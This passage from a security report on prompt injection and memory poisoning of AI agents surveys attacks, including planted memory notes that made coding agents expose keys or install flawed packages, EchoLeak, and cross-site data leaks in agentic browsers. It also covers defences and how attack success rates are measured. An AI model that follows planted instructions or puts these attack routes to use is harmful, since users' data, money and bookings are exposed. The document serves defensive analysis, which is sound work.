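The two factors need different defences. Better selection of passages lowers the first, and better weighing of evidence lowers the second. Many published figures cover only one factor, such as those from Wen and colleagues' shopping trials, which measured only the second.

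*SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agents' memories, summarises two attacks whose reported rates measure different things. AgentPoison, from 2024, planted entries in the knowledge bases that agents search and reached its goal in 62.6% of cases, a figure that covers both retrieving the poisoned content and acting on it. The later MemoryGraft attack planted 10 records in an agent's store of past experience. They made up 9% of the store's 110 records, yet the rate of poisoned retrieval was 48%. That rate does not measure how often the agent went on to do something wrong. The 62.6% and 48% figures come from different systems, so multiplying them would be meaningless.

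A store of 110 records is also very small. *SMSR* notes that legitimate entries dilute an attack, so a company with a large index of hotel pages may be less exposed. But even a large index has data voids, where few pages are relevant to a question. A question about a small guesthouse may match just three pages, and an attacker could have written two of them.

Source records are probably the most useful defence here. If the travel company knows which site supplied each passage, it can delete everything from a bad site at once. If it also logs which passages the model read for each answer, it can work out which customers received bad advice. Dated copies of the index would let it restore a version from before the attack. Removing near-copies, which helped in Metales and colleagues' tests, applies here too. There is little evidence that such measures stop a determined attacker. According to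 *SMSR*, the papers that introduced these attacks discuss only informal countermeasures, with no guarantee of how much protection they give.

### What planted notes did to coding agents

Many agents keep their memory in plain text files that they read at the start of a session or when a task seems to call for it. In *Bad Memory*, a University of Washington study, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) examined what happens once malicious text is in those files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted an instruction to expose a private key, install a software package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ordinary tasks that mentioned none of these things.

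The first three columns of results give the share of ten trials in which the agent followed the planted text. The last column comes from a separate test of three consecutive sessions. It gives the share of runs in which the text was still in memory at the end, averaged over the three instructions.

| Model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card | Text still in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
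| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

A result of 0% in only ten trials does not prove that a model is safe, because an attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all ten trials in about one of every 18 such tests. Each instruction was also in a different file, so the columns do not show which goal is easiest to achieve.

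The credit card is the closest of the three to the travel company's problem, because a planted recommendation looks much like a genuine preference. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all single-session trials and in 90% of trials in a later session. Opus 4.7 never recommended it; it identified the instruction as a probable injection, ignored it and asked whether the user wanted it deleted. Asking first left the text in place in 90% of runs, where a weaker model could read it next time. Haiku 4.5 deleted the instruction in four runs out of ten.

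GPT-5.2's 0% for the software package is misleading because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate but did not carry it out. In one example, it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package by hand.

Planted text can also spread beyond the memory. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and in every later one. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code from the first session, which already contained the harmful lines and made them look normal. Deleting the note after the first session would have left the harmful lines in the code. Similarly, the travel assistant might save an itinerary built around a hotel that a poisoned note had recommended.

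Memory poisoning has been demonstrated in a real product as well as in fictional workspaces. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco researchers in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory files. The change survived restarts and affected every project on the computer. Anthropic has since blocked that route. The study also cites a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign in which malicious add-ons for AI agents poisoned memory files. Both cases began with software that someone installed, so they are better evidence of what poisoned memory can do than of how easily a web page can poison it.

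### How a web page gets into memory

The evidence conflicts on how easily an attacker can make an agent save malicious outside text to its own memory. Gadgil and colleagues found this difficult in early attempts, so they planted the text in the agents' memory files themselves. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and other outside material to make assistants save false memories about their users. They succeeded in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6.

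The type of memory probably explains much of the gap. The coding agents' files hold standing instructions, and the agents seem to resist changes to them. A chat assistant's memory exists to collect facts about the user, so saving one more is routine. The travel assistant is much more like the chat assistant. But the "up to" figure comes from the most successful condition, and it covers only the saving of a false memory. For the attack to work, the assistant must also retrieve that memory later and act on it, which is why Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step separately.

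The delay makes the attack hard to see. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of poisoning through memory, describes what an agent recalls at the start of session $t$ as

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $M_{t-1}$ is the memory that the previous session left behind, $x_t$ is the user's new request and $\rho$ is whatever method the system uses to pick relevant notes. Nothing the attacker controls has to be present in session $t$. A monitor that watches only this session sees a normal request and a normal-looking note. *PerMIT* (2026) concludes that defences which examine one turn of a conversation at a time are not enough, and cites an attack that planted text through a single tool call and stayed dormant until a later session.

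Chu's survey had found no benchmark that tested attacks of this kind. *MemoryDojo* and *MemHarmBench*, both from November 2026, begin to fill this gap. *MemHarmBench* follows an instruction from when the agent first sees it, through its storage in memory, to its use in a later decision, so a team can tell whether its defence kept the instruction out of memory or only happened to block the final action.

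Poisoned memory can do more harm when users share it. *SMSR* describes an attack called MINJA, in which one user's queries led an agent to store poisoned records that it later retrieved for other people. Planting the records succeeded about 98% of the time. *PerMIT* adds that shared memory can contaminate other users' sessions even without an attack. The travel company gains little from pooling its customers' preferences, so it should store each customer's separately.

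### Review before writing, and deletion afterwards

Gadgil and colleagues recommend that a person review any change to the files with the most influence over an agent. They also suggest checking memory at the start of each session and dividing it into levels, so that a note from a less trusted source can supply a fact but cannot override a rule. They tested none of these proposals. *MemPoison* (2026) tested existing defences that check notes as the agent writes them, and found that they became much less effective against attacks subtler than direct corruption, such as notes that do harm only in combination or stay dormant until a certain context arises. A person reviewing one harmless-looking note at a time would probably miss these attacks too.

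Checks when a note is saved are still worth having, but the travel company should not depend on them. It could store each note with its source and record preferences only from the user's own words. A hotel's claim to be quiet would then be saved as the hotel's claim, with an expiry date. The assistant could use the claim, which might still be false, when comparing hotels, but could not treat it as something the user had asked for.

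A poisoned note in memory is easier to delete than poisoned content in a trained model, but someone has to delete it. Opus 4.7's results show that an agent can recognise a planted note and still not remove it. The service should quarantine a suspicious note automatically, so that no later session reads it while the user decides what to do. It also needs a record of which sessions used the note, because those sessions may have produced further notes, itineraries or bookings. An agent that rewrites its own software is harder to clean. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* lists a September 2026 study in which poisoned tests led self-modifying coding agents to write insecure code on unrelated tasks. In such a case there may be no single note to delete, and the operator would have to restore an earlier version of the agent.

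## What a hijacked agent can do: data theft, forged actions and fetched code

Once the travel assistant follows a malicious instruction, the damage depends mostly on what it can read, change and send.

The travel company decides which accounts and tools the assistant gets, so it can limit the harm even when an injection works.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Security engineers call this kind of theft exfiltration.

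The way to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Email is an obvious route, but any web request can carry data, including a request to load an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. An assistant that can open web pages can therefore leak data even if it cannot send messages.

Willison lists flaws of this kind in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave, which left the models as open to injection as before. This approach works within a single product, but it can't protect users who connect tools from several suppliers, because no supplier controls the combination. Sometimes a single tool is enough to make data theft possible. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read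 private code, and publish changes.

### EchoLeak

The best documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Security discovered that an email from a stranger could make Copilot disclose other data it could access, without the user clicking anything. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), an attacker could have obtained chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service.

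EchoLeak's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies it under CWE-74, a general category for injection flaws. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores are based on the attack being easy to carry out remotely without an account. Microsoft's is higher because Microsoft judged that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and included a small risk of altered data. Neither score accounts for how much a particular customer's Copilot could read, so each customer would have to assess that itself.

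Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, so customers had nothing to install. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company logs might have held no trace of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

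Both flaws could be exploited with an email, but a web page can have the same effect. In a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, included in Willison's archive of posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", a poisoned online guide made Google's Antigravity coding tool collect passwords and code and send them to a malicious site.

### The Rule of Two and what it misses

An attacker can do damage without getting any data out of the service, for example by instructing the agent to cancel all of a user's bookings. Willison (2025), in the series *Prompt injection*, acknowledges that the three conditions cover only data theft, and welcomes a broader rule from Meta.

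Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (for example, by making or cancelling a booking) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule is meant to apply until someone finds a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta modelled it partly on a 2019 rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. That rule, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*, lets code have at most two of three risky features: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

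In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web and has the user's private information, so Meta restricts its actions. A person must confirm every reservation or deposit, and the assistant may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself.

The table applies both rules to six things that could go wrong.

| Harm | Three conditions | Rule of Two |
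|---|---|---|
| A page makes the assistant send bank letters to a stranger | Covered | Covered |
| A page makes it cancel the user's bookings | Not covered | Covered |
| A page makes an agent with no private data post spam on public sites | Not covered | Not covered |
| A page makes the assistant recommend the wrong hotel | Not covered | Not covered |
| A page uses up its computing budget | Not covered | Not covered |
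| A note saved from a page makes it leak data in a later session | Covered if the note counts as untrusted | Covered if the note counts as untrusted |

Willison objected that Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as "safe", although such an agent can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but a company still has to decide which systems are sensitive, and an agent that is harmless to its user may be a nuisance to other people. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against spam or misinformation.

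Saved notes are easy to miss because the rule counts properties within a session, and a session that opens no web pages may still load a note that came from one.

### The same-origin policy

Since 1995, browsers have used the same-origin policy to stop one website from reading or controlling another. An origin is the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in a web address. If any of these differs between two pages, a script on one page cannot read the other's data, even when one page displays the other inside a frame. This protects a user who has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another.

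The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy a bank balance into a forum post, and the browser allows it on the assumption that the user meant to. An agent can copy it too, but it may be following instructions from a malicious page.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (April 2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven agentic browsers handle this problem. They built test websites and questioned each browser's agent about them in late January and early February 2026.

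| Browser | Read another site's content in a frame | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed into a page when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
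| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

A "no" can mean that the agent could not do something or that its model refused, and the tests did not always show which. A refusal is weaker protection because a better-written injection might overcome it.

On Atlas in Agent Mode, the researchers showed that a framed page could steal content from the page around it, and that an outer page could steal content from a frame. Theft by a framed page is the greater worry because an advertisement may sit in a frame on a page full of private data, whereas sites that hold private data often block other sites from framing them. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft. The researchers found no injection that worked on those three, but they had not tried to develop sophisticated ones.

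An agent with this much access could also forge actions, such as submitting a form on another site where the user is signed in. A successful injection would be particularly dangerous in Claude for Chrome, which can run code inside any page. The researchers demonstrated this ability by asking it to run code, not through an injection.

Some agents also mixed up information from different sites in their chat history. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that an agent could pick up a false bank telephone number from a fraudulent site and later present it as the real one, even without an injection.

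The researchers gave the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, but Perplexity also declined the report, according to a later University of Washington account. Requiring a complete attack may be fair when deciding which bug reports to accept, but a threat model also has to consider what happens after an injection succeeds.

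### SOPBench and a possible fix

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often agents carry data between sites. In its benchmark, SOPBench, an agent first handles private information on one site, such as an airline or a pharmacy, then does an ordinary task on a second site that contains an injection. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the targeted data into the second site.

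The researchers tested five browsers on 50 pairs of site types, using mostly synthetic pages. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Each pair had only three of those runs, so the results for individual pairs mean little. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, had 100 runs for each pair. With GPT-5.4, it leaked data into imitation Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on where the data came from. When the researchers used software to refine the injections, the range rose to 31–73%.

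Leaks into imitation Google Forms were much more common, at 81% to 100% even with the unrefined injections. This is probably because the attacker controls the whole form and typing information into a form is a normal part of the agent's work. A fake booking form would have the same advantages.

BrowserOS also leaked data without any attacker. When a page contained another site in a frame, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, the agent included the framed site's data every time. It did not leak data when it visited two sites in turn and neither contained an injection. A browser can therefore avoid this leak by hiding other sites' frames from the agent, but then the agent can't help with a payment form in such a frame.

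Wang and colleagues also built a defence called SOPGuard. It labels all content the agent reads with its origin and passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from that content, such as a summary. If the agent tries to write text into a page from a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard cut violations to zero and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%.

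The zero means that the browser interrupted every forbidden transfer, but a user who approves a malicious transfer still loses the data. Part of SOPGuard's security check also relies on the agent's own model to judge which earlier text it used, because labelling everything with every site visited would cause constant false alarms. With the two larger models, the labels closely matched those of human annotators.

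SOPGuard is a research prototype. Among the vendors, Google limits the agent in Chrome to sites related to the task, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. Anthropic blocks its browser agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks. According to the University of Washington's account, there is no clear way yet to solve the problem without limiting what the browsers can do.

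### Tools and software from the web

Some agents also get new tools from outside suppliers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models. The engineer Goedecke compares connecting to an MCP server with adding a third-party library to a program, except that nobody can inspect the code and the supplier can change it at any time.

A newer proposal, WebMCP, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. A hotel could provide a function for finding available rooms, for example, so the agent doesn't have to work out which buttons to click. Google announced a public trial in Chrome 149 in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* (2026).

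Chrome for Developers (June 9, 2026) warned that a malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters, and that a legitimate site's tool can return a stranger's malicious comment along with its ordinary results. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, add that third-party scripts can change a site's tools in the middle of a session, so checking the tools once at the start isn't enough. These attacks can do serious harm because, as Huang (2025) points out in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a browser agent may have the user's identity and payment details as well as information from several sites.

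In companion guidance, Chrome for Developers (2026) asks sites to label tools that only read, tools that return untrusted content, and tools with serious effects, such as booking travel. Agents can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But sites label their own tools, so a dishonest site could label a purchase as read-only. The travel company should let labels from sites it hasn't vetted trigger a confirmation but never remove one.

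Coding agents face a further risk because they install and publish software. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes how an attack on an agent that sorted bug reports compromised production releases of Cline, a coding tool. An attack like this can reach everyone who installs the software. The travel assistant isn't exposed to this risk because it does not install packages, but the company's programmers may be if they use coding agents to build it. Those agents should install only approved versions of packages, and an agent that reads strangers' bug reports should not be able to publish a release.

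### Pages that waste resources

A page can also harm a service just by using up its computing resources. A very long response can also overfill the context, so that the service cuts out useful material or the model reasons less well. Chrome for Developers advises agent developers to set a length limit on every incoming response and reject anything longer. The travel company should also limit the time, number of steps and cost of each task, since a length limit may not catch a page that never finishes loading but contains hardly any text. These limits will sometimes reject a genuine page, such as a hotel's long booking conditions, and the assistant should then tell the user that it could not read the page.

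### Restricting access and outgoing requests

The oldest design defence is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The travel assistant needs only booking confirmations from the mailbox, so an ordinary program could find them and pass it just the dates and reference numbers. The company could also replace the saved card with a payment authorisation limited to one hotel and a maximum amount.

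The operating system can enforce some limits regardless of the model's output. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a tool called nono that blocks an agent from sensitive files and keeps passwords out of its memory. Another product, OpenClaw, can run an agent's tools in a separate container for each session, but users have to turn this on, and the separation is not perfect, according to its documentation. The main difficulty with least privilege is that someone has to work out beforehand what each task needs. If they allow too little, the assistant fails at reasonable requests.

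ChatGPT Atlas launched with a logged-out mode, which works much like Trail of Bits' suggestion of a separate browser without logins. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended it for tasks that don't need the user's accounts and said logged-in mode was best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison likes the logged-out mode but thinks it's unfair to leave ordinary users to decide when logging in is safe.

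The travel company could make that decision for its users. One session, with no access to users' accounts, would search for hotels and return only names, prices and dates in a fixed format. A second session would make the booking without reading the original pages. The format would keep out a paragraph of instructions, though a false price could still get through. The second session also couldn't answer questions about details that the format leaves out, such as whether the hotel has a lift.

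Limits on outgoing requests can stop a hijacked agent from sending out private data. Meta's travel assistant can't open web addresses it has composed itself, because they could contain such data. This is inconvenient for hotel searches, since many booking sites put the dates and number of guests in the address. The company could have ordinary software build those addresses from the user's request, but it would need to support each booking site separately. It would also have to restrict images and links in the assistant's answers, because they can leak data too.

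### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Dual-model designs divide the work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't act. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system develops this idea. Willison, who had seen little progress on prompt injection in two and a half years, called it "a promising new direction".

For a hotel booking, a system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

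1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program, for example to find three hotels, compare their prices and book the cheapest.
2. The program fetches the hotels' pages and gives them to the quarantined model, which extracts the prices.
3. Before each tool call, a conventional program checks whether the rules allow those particular values to go to that tool.

A hidden instruction on a hotel's page reaches only the quarantined model. As with compile-and-execute, it can falsify a price but can't add a step to the program. Fides, another system of this type, labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and hides some tool results from the planning model.

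Piet and colleagues explain why designs such as CaMeL and Fides are hard to use on ordinary websites. Researchers evaluated them with tools that have clear meanings, such as "send a message". A browser agent has actions such as "click", which may open a hotel's page, pay for a room or delete a booking, depending on what is on the screen. In one dual-model system for controlling a computer, the quarantined model finds where to click. If a malicious page misleads that model, the program carries out the planned click on the wrong button.

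The site functions that Piet and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, but someone must build, check and update them for every site. WebMCP might eventually supply some of them, though the travel company should use only functions from sites it has vetted.

A cheaper option is a critic, a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's request and has no access to the untrusted pages. Chrome for Developers suggests this for WebMCP agents. A critic should detect an email to a stranger when the user only asked to find a hotel. It is less likely to detect a booking at the wrong hotel, because that action looks like what the user asked for.

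### Confirmation prompts and habitual approval

Meta's rule, SOPGuard and Chrome's guidance all rely on asking the user for confirmation at critical moments. Such requests stopped many of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injections. But the researchers cite earlier studies showing that people often miss or ignore security warnings, and that frequent prompts make them less careful. Meta also notes that its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

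Atlas has a Watch Mode that is supposed to pause the agent when the user looks away from a sensitive site. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site just after the browser's launch in October 2025, the agent kept working. Some products now ask for approval less often. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans, so Claude Code can proceed without asking the user about every action. Fewer prompts reduce fatigue, but other safeguards then have to catch harmful actions that the user no longer reviews.

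The travel company should save its approval prompts for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as paying for a room. Ordinary software should write the prompt and take the hotel's name, the dates and the full price from the payment order, because a hijacked assistant could describe the payment misleadingly. The assistant should also be unable to click the approval button. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest a secure interface that only a person can operate.

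Even a well-designed approval prompt works only if the user reads it, and someone who has approved twenty harmless requests will probably approve the next one without looking. For routine actions such as opening pages, the company should therefore rely on fixed limits instead.

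## Testing: what attack success rates show

Before the travel company relies on a model's resistance or its own safeguards, it has to find out how often attacks get past them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Developers publish these rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. One test can produce very different rates, so readers need to know what a percentage is a percentage of before they can interpret it.

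### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

A scenario consists of a task for the agent, a place where the attacker can write, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to send a private file. An attempt is one try at making the attack work in that scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

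Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, shows how much per-attempt and per-scenario success rates can differ. In its computer-use test, where the agent operates a computer through the screen as a person would, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario, so the per-scenario rate was one in 14, or 7.1%.

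The per-attempt rate is better for estimating the total harm from an attack that many users will encounter. If the travel assistant reads 100,000 malicious pages and follows the instructions in 0.2% of them, the company should expect about 200 successful attacks. The per-scenario rate is better for judging what a patient attacker can do to one target. This rate rises with the number of attempts, so a result such as "11 of 129 scenarios" is incomplete unless the report also states that the attacker had ten tries at each.

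Testers also have to decide how to handle attacks that the agent never sees. If they count these as failed attacks, an agent that gets lost before it reaches the malicious page will look safer than it is. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic calculated the attack success rate only over attacks the model had encountered. For its current test, it chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack.

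### What happens after k attempts

Some developers also report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Benchmark results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, can be used to check this formula. Gray Swan built the benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The table compares the formula with the July results that Anthropic published. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

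| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates all three, and rounding doesn't explain the gap. Even if Opus 5's true rate for one attempt were only 0.15%, the formula would give 2.2%.

The attempts are not independent because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an assistant resists every attack in 99 scenarios but fails 20% of the time in one other. Its average rate for one attempt is 0.2%, the same as Opus 5's. After 15 attempts, an attack has almost certainly succeeded in the weak scenario but none has in the other 99, so the average is just under 1%, rather than the 3% expected if attempts were independent.

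Opus 5's computer-use results fit this explanation. With a 0.54% success rate and 200 independent attempts per scenario, the formula predicts that attacks would succeed at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but they succeeded in only one. In an older and more extreme result, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a similar test without safeguards. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the reported success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6%. In some scenarios, the model seems not to have failed at all.

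A few weaknesses may therefore cause most of the successful attacks, and fixing them could help a defender a great deal. But a low average can also hide one situation in which the agent fails regularly. The travel company should look at the results for each scenario, because the weak one might involve the booking form.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. The formula assumes that the fifteenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who learns from failures improves. The formula could underestimate the risk from such an attacker, and a rate measured on single attempts with old attacks is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

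### Old attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest test to run replays a fixed set of known attacks, and a team can repeat it every time something changes. But developers train and adjust their models against known attacks, so the score improves faster than real security does. Anthropic warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security", and has stopped reporting one older benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

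Gray Swan's benchmark combines features of a fixed set and a live contest. People wrote the attacks in public competitions while trying to make leading models leak data, destroy files or send money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attacks are therefore varied and realistic, but the benchmark does not adapt them to the model under test.

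An adaptive attacker changes its attack after seeing how the system and its defences respond. Anthropic uses one called Shade, also from Gray Swan, which combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human testers. For the coding test, Shade was trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. It had therefore adapted to the scenarios and to Opus 5's predecessors, but not to Opus 5.

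The browser test has a similar limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic took its browser attacks from tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and applied them to newer models. The attacks still worked on those models when no extra safeguards were present, but an attacker who could study the newer model and its safeguards might have found better ones.

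In other respects these tests are harsher than real life. The attacker can practise on the exact test scenarios and make hundreds of attempts. A criminal attacking the travel assistant would not know all the details of the system, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The company running the assistant shouldn't rely too heavily on these obstacles, because an attacker can practise privately on a publicly available assistant before publishing a page.

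Human testers are slow and expensive but good at noticing product features nobody thought to test. Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts and repeat them on the next version. Anthropic has used both, and its earlier system cards included results from a live bug bounty in which participants attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the Opus 5 bounty when it released the model, so the launch figures did not include results from people who had been free to attack Opus 5 itself.

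People other than the developer can also automate testing. MUZZLE, a research system published in February 2026, uses AI agents to test web agents. It first monitors the web agent during an ordinary task and identifies which parts of the pages influence its actions. It then writes malicious instructions suited to the task and to those parts of the pages, runs the task again, and uses the record of each failure to revise the next attempt. With little human help, it found 37 new attacks on four web applications, covering ten attacker goals. Two started in one application and did their damage in another.

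MUZZLE's 37 is a count of attacks found, not a success rate, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's percentages. Searching for attacks in this way can show whether the team has missed any weaknesses. For example, MUZZLE found attacks that crossed between applications, which a test confined to one site could never find. The travel company could use a similar system to search for weak points before launch, then add whatever it finds to a fixed set of tests for later versions.

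### The same model with and without safeguards

Developers can test the model alone or the whole product, including its safeguards. Anthropic's main safeguards against injection are probes, which flag text in tool results that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Some products also have auto mode, in which an attack must get past both the probes and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that blocks dangerous actions.

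The table shows Anthropic's July results for two models. Both had extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts, turned on. Each cell gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The safeguards were probes in the coding and computer use tests, and auto mode in the browser tests.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
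|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Auto mode made by far the biggest difference. Nearly a third of the browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 on its own, but only one attempt in 1,290 succeeded with auto mode. Most of that protection came from outside the model, which supports the advice to put controls around a model. However, auto mode's controls include AI classifiers, which can also make mistakes.

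The probes helped less in the computer-use test. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in eight of 14 scenarios with probes and seven without. The probes probably did not cause the extra loss, since a few lucky attempts can change a count that small. Opus 5 without extended thinking also did slightly worse with probes, but that difference is noise, since Anthropic traces it to one additional successful attack in 2,800 attempts.

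The rows shouldn't be compared with each other because they involve different attackers and different numbers of attempts, so the table doesn't show that browsing is more dangerous than coding. It does show that a model can be strong in one setting and weak in another. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, did better than Opus 5 on the browser test without safeguards, where 0.93% of attempts succeeded, but worse on computer use, where 2.25% did. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. A company whose AI reads web pages through a browser should choose its model on browser results, and cannot assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

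Which column applies to the travel company depends on what it buys. Auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products, so a company that takes only the model and connects it to its own tools gets something closer to the bare result, before counting any safeguards it adds. The bare figure doesn't apply to customers of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the browser tests took place, because Cowork always runs with at least the probes.

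### One model in two system cards

Opus 5's results are very different in the July and September system cards. All figures below come from tests with extended thinking and without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Test of Opus 5 | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, share of attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% |
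| Coding, scenarios with a success | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The difference between the two headline figures is more likely due to changes in the tests than to the model becoming less safe over the summer. Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Anthropic also stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in recent competitions, because attacks written against a model tend to work better on it.

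The September tests also added fallbacks. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, it can pass the request to an older model, often Opus 4.8, which is much easier to hijack. In July, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded on the coding test. If about a third of the September attempts on Opus 5 went to Opus 4.8, that alone would produce a rate close to the new one. Sonnet 5's result with thinking barely changed between the two cards, which also suggests that the attacks had not become much stronger.

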